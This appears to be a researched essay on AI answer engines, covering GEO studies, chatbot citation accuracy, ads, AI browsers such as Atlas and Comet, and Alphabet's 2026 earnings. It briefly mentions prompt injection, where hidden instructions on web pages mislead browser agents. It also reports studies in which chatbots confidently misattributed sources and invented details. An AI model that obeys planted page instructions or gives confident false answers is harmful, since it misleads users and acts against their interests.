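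Some of the marketers' advice has experimental support. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, who introduced the term in *GEO* (2024), gave a model a question and a fixed set of source pages, rewrote one of the pages, and measured how prominent it became in the answer. Adding quotations, statistics and citations raised a page's visibility by up to 40 percent, while stuffing it with keywords did little. But because the sources were fixed, the experiment didn't test whether these changes help a page get selected as a source, which has to happen before it can appear in a real answer.

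Chen and Koudas included that earlier step. Over 90 days they collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about two markets, home internet and a niche kind of business software. In the home-internet answers, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18 percent more citations than pages without one. But the most-cited sites also used such blocks nearly twice as often as the least-cited sites, so the difference may have come from the sites rather than the blocks. Among pages of the same site, those with a question block had 3 percent fewer citations, a difference that could easily be chance. Lists and tables made no reliable difference either.

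Pages with a title or paragraph that closely matched people's questions were cited more often, by roughly 15 percent for a page that matched one standard deviation better than average. But all the page features together explained under 3 percent of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among pages of the same site, while how often and how high ChatGPT's own searches returned a page explained 32 percent. These are associations, but they weaken the usual evidence for GEO, which comes from comparing pages from different sites.

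The advice about Reddit depends on the engine. Reddit supplied 13 percent of Gemini's citations, while ChatGPT often retrieved Reddit threads but seldom cited them. *AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025) cites earlier research that found AI search engines favored independent, authoritative sites and almost never used social platforms.

Mentions on other people's sites matter most for little-known companies. When ChatGPT cited an outside page that named a small software vendor, the odds that the answer also named the vendor rose about fortyfold. For the big internet providers, the odds rose about fourfold, because the model could already name those brands without such a page. In the home-internet answers, 46 percent of ChatGPT's mentions of a brand the user hadn't named had no support from any page it cited.

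Just Minute's *SEO is Dead, Say Hello to GEO!* reprints the subheading of Herrman's column, which described GEO as "trying to trick AI chatbots". Brand names alone can affect chatbots' answers. In one experiment, Chen and Koudas randomly assigned brand names to product profiles and told the model that the names carried no information. The same profile still reached ChatGPT's top three 80 percent of the time under one name and 39 percent under another. A company can't easily change what a model has learned about its name, but it can invent a subject that nobody else covers. For example, Iyer's made-up word got into ChatGPT from a single page.

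The newsletter Just A Minute quoted the headline to object to it, and many SEO practitioners think GEO is mostly SEO under a new name. Dejan's *Another failed attempt to kill SEO* treats the term as a rebranding promoted by staff at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz who were unknown in the search trade. The objection has some force, since a crawler still has to reach the page, and a benchmark cited by Chen and Koudas found most GEO methods useless or harmful while conventional SEO still worked. But a high rank on Google doesn't reliably carry over to ChatGPT. About half the pages ChatGPT retrieved came from websites in Google's top 50, yet the two nearly always chose different pages from those sites.

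Herrman infers that the web may come to be written by machines for machines. Metehan Yesilyurt, a colleague of Rudzki's, tested an extreme case by building a site with one billion pages to see how many ChatGPT's crawler would copy. By early September 2026 it had copied 6 million and was requesting 35,000 an hour. At that rate, copying the whole site would take more than three years. The crawler will evidently read pages with no human audience, though this doesn't mean that ChatGPT will cite them. Chen and Koudas's results also give publishers less reason to write for machines than Herrman feared, since a passage that answers a common question plainly also suits human readers.

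### How often the answers are wrong

Herrman grants that answer engines are quick, uncluttered and often right, but he complains that they fill gaps with nonsense where a search engine would find nothing.

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism has tested whether chatbots can identify the sources of quotations that a search engine can find. In its first test, described in Columbia Journalism Review, researchers gave ChatGPT 200 quotations, taken from ten articles by each of 20 publishers. Searching for any of these quotations in Google or Bing would bring up the original article among the top three results. ChatGPT got the source partly or entirely wrong for 153 of them, and said only seven times that it couldn't answer.

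Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar extended the test to eight chatbots in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025). They gave each chatbot 200 article excerpts and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address of the source, making 1,600 queries in all. More than 60 percent of the answers were wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37 percent wrong, and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did worst, with 94 percent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signaled doubt in only 15 of its answers, and never declined to answer.

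Search engines are best at finding an exact string of words, and few people use a chatbot for that, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary questions. But the chatbot failed in the way Herrman describes, by writing a confident answer when it couldn't find the page.

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested more typical questions in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and rated about 3,000 answers. They found that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems affected 31 percent, and major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated details, affected 20 percent. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its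 answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three were below 40 percent. The broadcasters had a stake in the result because they were judging how AI companies used their journalism. The 20 percent figure is a better guide to how often answers were false than the more widely quoted 45 percent.

The companies have since replaced the models in all these tests, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to current ones. The measurements from 2026 suggest that some errors will persist even with better models, because the material the models receive can be incomplete or out of date. For news, Resoneo found that ChatGPT often works from a rewritten summary of the article, about 1,100 characters long, which OpenAI stores and reuses. In OpenAI's main index, 13 percent of the stored extracts were more than a month behind the crawler.

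Citations are also less dependable than they appear in the apps. In Chen and Koudas's collection, ChatGPT cited nothing in 31 percent of its answers about home internet, and Perplexity cited nothing in 96 percent. By contrast, *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) found that Perplexity cited more sources per question than ChatGPT or Google. Chen and Koudas used small models through developer interfaces, so how much a reader can check seems to depend heavily on the version of the chatbot. OpenAI warns that citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises people to open them, but the Pew study found that Google's users rarely opened the sources cited in AI Overviews.

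### What people learn from an answer

Randomized experiments support both parts of Herrman's judgment. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had people choose between cars using either a search engine or a chatbot-style tool. The chatbot group finished faster and did about as well on routine questions. But when the tool's information was wrong, most people relied on it and chose badly.

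People may learn less from a chatbot's answer, even a correct one, than from a list of links. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In one, people used either a chatbot or web links to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. The chatbot group felt they had learned less, and their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and varied less from person to person. Readers, who didn't know how the writers had done their research, were less inclined to follow the chatbot group's advice.

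The difference remained when both groups saw the same core facts, and when the chatbot's summary came with live links. Melumad and Yun argue that this is because people learn more when they have to find and combine the information themselves. The experiments measured learning mainly by what people reported and wrote shortly afterward, so they don't show how much either group remembered later.

### Advertising in the answers

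Herrman forecast that AI companies would sell advertising inside their answers. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort". In February 2026 the company began testing ads in ChatGPT with American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer, and OpenAI says they don't influence the answers.

Google introduced ads earlier. It has shown them with AI Overviews since 2024 and began testing them in AI Mode in 2025, before the "conversational discovery ads" of 2026. Perplexity introduced sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024, but by February 2026 it was dropping advertising out of concern that ads would make people distrust its answers.

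Herrman's forecast has therefore held for the two largest companies. Both label paid product listings, but not recommendations that marketers have won through GEO.

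## AI browsers: Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and the contest with Google Chrome

On a computer, many people open ChatGPT or Perplexity inside Chrome, Google's browser, which has a Google search bar at the top of every window. In 2025 both companies followed Google's example and released their own browsers, Perplexity's Comet in July and OpenAI's Atlas in October. Platformer's *The AI browser wars are about to begin* describes how Chrome's omnibox, a single bar for both addresses and searches, encouraged people to search more, and how Google's influence over the web grew with Chrome's market share. Reuters' *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas* (2025) described Atlas as an attempt to weaken Chrome's dominance of the browser market. OpenAI discontinued Atlas less than ten months after its launch, but most of its features remain in other products.

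### How an AI browser works

Comet and Atlas both run on Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome and Microsoft's Edge. Chromium loads pages, runs their code and supports Chrome's extensions, so the maker of an AI browser can skip the hardest engineering and start with the chatbot. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* described the first version of Atlas as "mostly just Chrome", with OpenAI's services in place of Google's.

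Typing a web address into Atlas's address bar opened a page as usual, but a question or a few keywords went to ChatGPT, which wrote an answer and put lists of links, images and news behind separate tabs. This works badly for someone looking for a particular site or place. A *Fast Company* reviewer, quoted in Slashdot's *Do AI Browsers Exist For You*, typed "Sichuan Chili" to find a nearby restaurant and got a long description of the peppers. Padilla and colleagues had found that people who take up chatbots still use search engines to find sites by name, but Atlas sent those searches to its chatbot first.

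The second addition is a chat sidebar. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, explains that the panel opens next to a web page and automatically receives its content, so the user doesn't have to copy and paste it. Some browsers extend this to every open tab. Atlas also had "browser memories", an optional setting that let ChatGPT keep key details from the pages a person visited and use them in later answers.

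In agent mode, the chatbot operates the browser itself. It receives the current page, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and receives the updated page, repeating this until it finishes the task or gets stuck. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) advised site owners to add ARIA tags, labels that screen readers use to describe buttons to blind people, because the agent can use them too. At launch the agent could not download files, install extensions or access other programs on the computer, and it paused on banking sites until the user was watching.

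Malicious web pages can mislead an AI browser's agent with hidden instructions. Ruwitch (2025) reported for NPR that OpenAI described this problem as unsolved.

### One shopping trip

Someone with three beach tents open in three tabs can ask the sidebar which one packs smallest for under $150. The browser sends the question and the contents of the three pages to the company's servers. The model finds the prices and packed sizes, which each shop has probably put in a different place, and writes a comparison. If browser memories are on, the person can ask a week later for "the tents I was looking at" without having saved anything. In agent mode, the chatbot can put the chosen tent in a cart. In a similar OpenAI demonstration, a parent asked for "the usual beach-day stuff", and the agent filled a cart on the delivery service Instacart, choosing SPF 50 sunscreen without further instructions.

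A search engine would have recorded the query and the results the person opened. The browser's maker can also learn which tents the person shortlisted, which features decided their choice, and what they bought. Months before Atlas came out, The Information wrote that a browser would let OpenAI learn how people work, shop and entertain themselves online, which could help it in businesses it hadn't yet started. OpenAI has since started one of those businesses, advertising in ChatGPT.

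OpenAI let users hide individual sites from ChatGPT, and by default it did not train its models on the pages they browsed. But if a user had allowed training on their chats, OpenAI could also train on pages they had attached through the sidebar, as in the tent comparison, and on any browser memories that informed those chats.

On November 27, 2026, two Californians filed a proposed class action in federal court over Comet's history setting, accusing Perplexity of collecting more than its users agreed to (Chen, 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026), the plaintiffs say that one built-in extension watches the active tab and passes each new address to a second extension, which sends it to Perplexity with identifiers for the device and the visitor. They allege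 that this happens even after a user switches off access to browsing history and before the user has opened the assistant. Full addresses often contain what a person has typed into a site's own search box. No court has tested the claims, but an engineer could check them by recording what Comet sends.

### Why OpenAI wanted a browser

Herrman's October 2025 column in Intelligencer began by noting that OpenAI, which usually rushes to be first, had released Atlas into a crowded market. Google and Microsoft were already adding chatbots to Chrome and Edge, he wrote, and the new browsers had mostly settled on a chat sidebar on the right, which "may end up being this era's version of the 'omnibox'". If so, the company whose chatbot fills the sidebar would gain some of the power over people's questions that Google got from the address bar.

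The reason promised in his headline has to do with work. In a passage that Slashdot quoted, crediting Intelligencer without naming him, Herrman writes that OpenAI wants to be in the browser because computer users, especially office workers, "spend all their time" there, and because so much valuable information flows through it. He also writes that for a company hoping to train models to do white-collar jobs, "millions of browser sessions would be a pretty valuable source of data."

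A recording of an office worker preparing an expense report shows steps that the finished report doesn't, such as which tabs the worker opened, what they copied from each, and where they went back to fix a mistake. An agent has to produce that whole sequence of steps, and the public web contains few examples of such sequences.

OpenAI agreed with the first half of this argument. "The browser is already where a ton of work and life happens," Altman said at the launch, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser* (2025). The company said it wanted to build a "super-assistant" that understands a person's world and helps them reach their goals. The second half is harder to establish, since the training default is evidence against it. When OpenAI announced the end of Atlas, its James Sun told users "You taught us how agents can help", according to MacTrast's *OpenAI Shutting Down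 Its ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. This indicates that the company learned about agents from how people used the browser, but not that it trained models on their sessions.

John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, a blog about Apple and its competitors, reached a similar view after using Atlas for a week. In *Thoughts, Observations, and Links Regarding ChatGPT Atlas*, he concluded that the browser's purpose was to give ChatGPT the personal context of his digital life, which it couldn't get otherwise. This motive is narrower than the one Herrman describes, because personal context makes ChatGPT more useful to the person who supplied it, while training data from office work would help OpenAI build a product that does such work for anyone.

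Gruber also doubted the premise that a browser holds a person's whole life. He does his email, notes and writing in separate apps, and he pointed out that most people's main computer is a phone, where they use apps more than websites. This is a good objection, but it applies less to Herrman's version of the idea, which is about people who use computers for work.

The harshest criticism came from Anil Dash, a technologist and longtime blogger. In *ChatGPT's Atlas*, Dash (2025) called Atlas the first browser that actively fights against the web. He searched for "Taylor Swift showgirl" and got an AI-written summary that looked like a page of results but had no link to the singer's own website. He also disliked having to guess which typed command would work, whereas the web had let people see their choices and click on one.

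Dash's most serious charge, reversing OpenAI's use of the word "agent," is that "you are the agent for ChatGPT." Publishers have been blocking AI companies' crawlers, but they won't block their own readers, so a reader with the sidebar open gives ChatGPT access to pages it could not have reached alone. Confidential work documents are exposed in the same way. CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) reported that month that publishers struggle to control this kind of access. Dash overstated one part of his case, though, when he wrote that OpenAI uses everything it stores in memories to train a model about the user. The company's terms made training on browsed pages optional and excluded sites that had opted out of its training crawler, whatever the user chose. Under those terms, ChatGPT could still read a page and summarize it for the person who had it open.

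### Trials of the first version

Few reviewers got much use out of agent mode. Dash asked it to book a direct flight, specifying the airports and the date. It navigated the airline's site smoothly but chose a date weeks off, which he noticed only when he was about to confirm. Willison, whom Gruber quotes, found it "like watching a first-time computer user painstakingly learn to use a mouse". The *Fast Company* reviewer got Comet to fill a grocery cart, which "felt like a triumph", but at other times the AI ran into obstacles and wasted his time. He also missed ordinary conveniences, such as a way to search open tabs.

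Ben Goodger, who led Atlas's engineering and had helped create Firefox and Chrome, said his team wanted ChatGPT to be "the beating heart of Atlas", not a button added to an old browser. Gruber thought Atlas felt like "Chrome with a chat button bolted on". In *Cloud Compute Atlas*, the blogger thezvi asked why OpenAI hadn't just made a browser extension.

These impressions come from a handful of people in the browser's first weeks, and the models and software have changed a great deal since. They are better evidence of why people might not have switched in 2025 than of what an agent can do in a browser now.

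### What became of Atlas and Comet

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Atlas. Its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave the date as August 9. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) described the decision as a reshuffle in which OpenAI was cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic. The company merged ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the functions of Atlas into one desktop app, alongside a new set of tools called ChatGPT Work. The name, at least, fits Herrman's argument that OpenAI was targeting people's working lives.

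The app does more than Atlas did at first. According to 9to5Mac, its built-in browser's features include multiple tabs, downloads, website logins, password management and extensions. A second browser runs on OpenAI's servers, where agents can finish a task without the user's computer, so the automated browsing Srinivas described to Herrman in 2024 no longer requires a person to have the page open. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months*, ChatGPT can also click, type and move files across a computer's programs in the background, once or on a schedule.

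OpenAI now offers an extension that puts ChatGPT in Chrome's sidebar, much as thezvi had suggested. The sidebar, which Herrman compared to the omnibox, has outlasted Atlas. OpenAI had encouraged people to switch to Atlas by raising their usage limits for up to seven days if they made it their default browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* explains how to import old bookmarks into Chrome and warns former users not to assume that uninstalling Atlas deletes their browser memories.

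Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI's 'Vibe Lifing' Browser Won't Hurt Google* (2025) predicted at Atlas's launch that the browser was unlikely to win over many Chrome users. The closure is consistent with that forecast, but it doesn't show how many people used Atlas, and a company may drop a product people like if its features fit better elsewhere.

Comet is still available, and Perplexity updated the iPhone version in October 2026 to suit Apple's folding phone (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*). But in September the company began requiring separate "Computer credits" before the assistant could control the browser, which angered paying subscribers (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*). Cost may explain the change, because an agent needs many calls to a model for each task.

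### Whether Google is losing its users

Neither browser displaced Chrome, but people can stop using Google's search engine and still use its browser. When Atlas came out, Intelligencer put ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions. Google has since reported larger figures, with more than 1 billion monthly users for AI Mode by May 2026. In October, Pichai said that the Gemini app, Google's separate chatbot and a direct rival to ChatGPT, had also reached 1 billion users (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*).

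These numbers count people, not questions, and the same person can be in all of them. Someone who follows a link into AI Mode once a month counts as much as someone who asks ChatGPT fifty questions a day. The numbers can't show who answers most of the world's questions, but they make it hard to argue that only Google's competitors have chatbots.

Pichai also said that the number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years. This agrees with the finding by Shi and colleagues that opening ChatGPT's search to everyone caused no measurable overall fall in conventional searches. But AI Mode invites follow-up questions, and if Google counts each one as a query, the total could rise quickly even if people brought it no more problems than before.

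### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12.64 percent to $283.82 on October 29, 2026, the day after the company published its results for July to September. Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) called it the biggest one-day fall since the company went public 22 years earlier.

The results themselves were mixed. Huamani reported the following changes from the same quarter of 2025:

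| | July–September 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $127.6 billion | up 25% |
| Search and related advertising | $63.3 billion | up 12% |
| YouTube advertising | $11.2 billion | up 9% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | up 103% |
| Net income | $26.2 billion | down 25% |

Search still brought in about half of Alphabet's revenue, and its sales rose by almost $7 billion from a year before. But Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to other companies, supplied about three-fifths of Alphabet's revenue growth, while search supplied only a little over a quarter.

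Marketplace blamed the fall mainly on advertising sales, which had raised fears of an AI-driven downturn. Search had grown more slowly than some analysts expected. With the market worried about AI taking revenue from Google's main business, "investors need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating," the fund manager David Wagner told Huamani. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) blamed AI search's difficulty making money.

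TechSpot's explanation is plausible, but the published revenue figures don't separate AI answers from ordinary results. A figure for query growth would help show whether Google is earning less from each query. If queries rose by 15 percent, 12 percent more revenue would mean Google earned nearly 3 percent less from each one. If they rose by 8 percent, it would have earned almost 4 percent more. Agarwal and Sen found no measurable change in clicks on advertisements when AI Overviews appeared, which suggests any loss comes from AI Mode or from people asking questions elsewhere.

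Investors who thought Google search was healthy could still have sold Alphabet shares for other reasons. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) emphasized that Alphabet had spent more on equipment during the quarter than its operations brought in, and the company expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Earnings were also 89 cents a share below analysts' estimates, and losses on investments in other companies accounted for 55 cents of the shortfall.

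Battelle thought the search business was vulnerable in the move to answer engines but would survive it. The quarter's figures fit that view. Sales grew 12 percent in a year, so the business isn't collapsing. But advertising revenue would probably be slow to reflect a change in people's habits, since Google can earn more from the searches it keeps.
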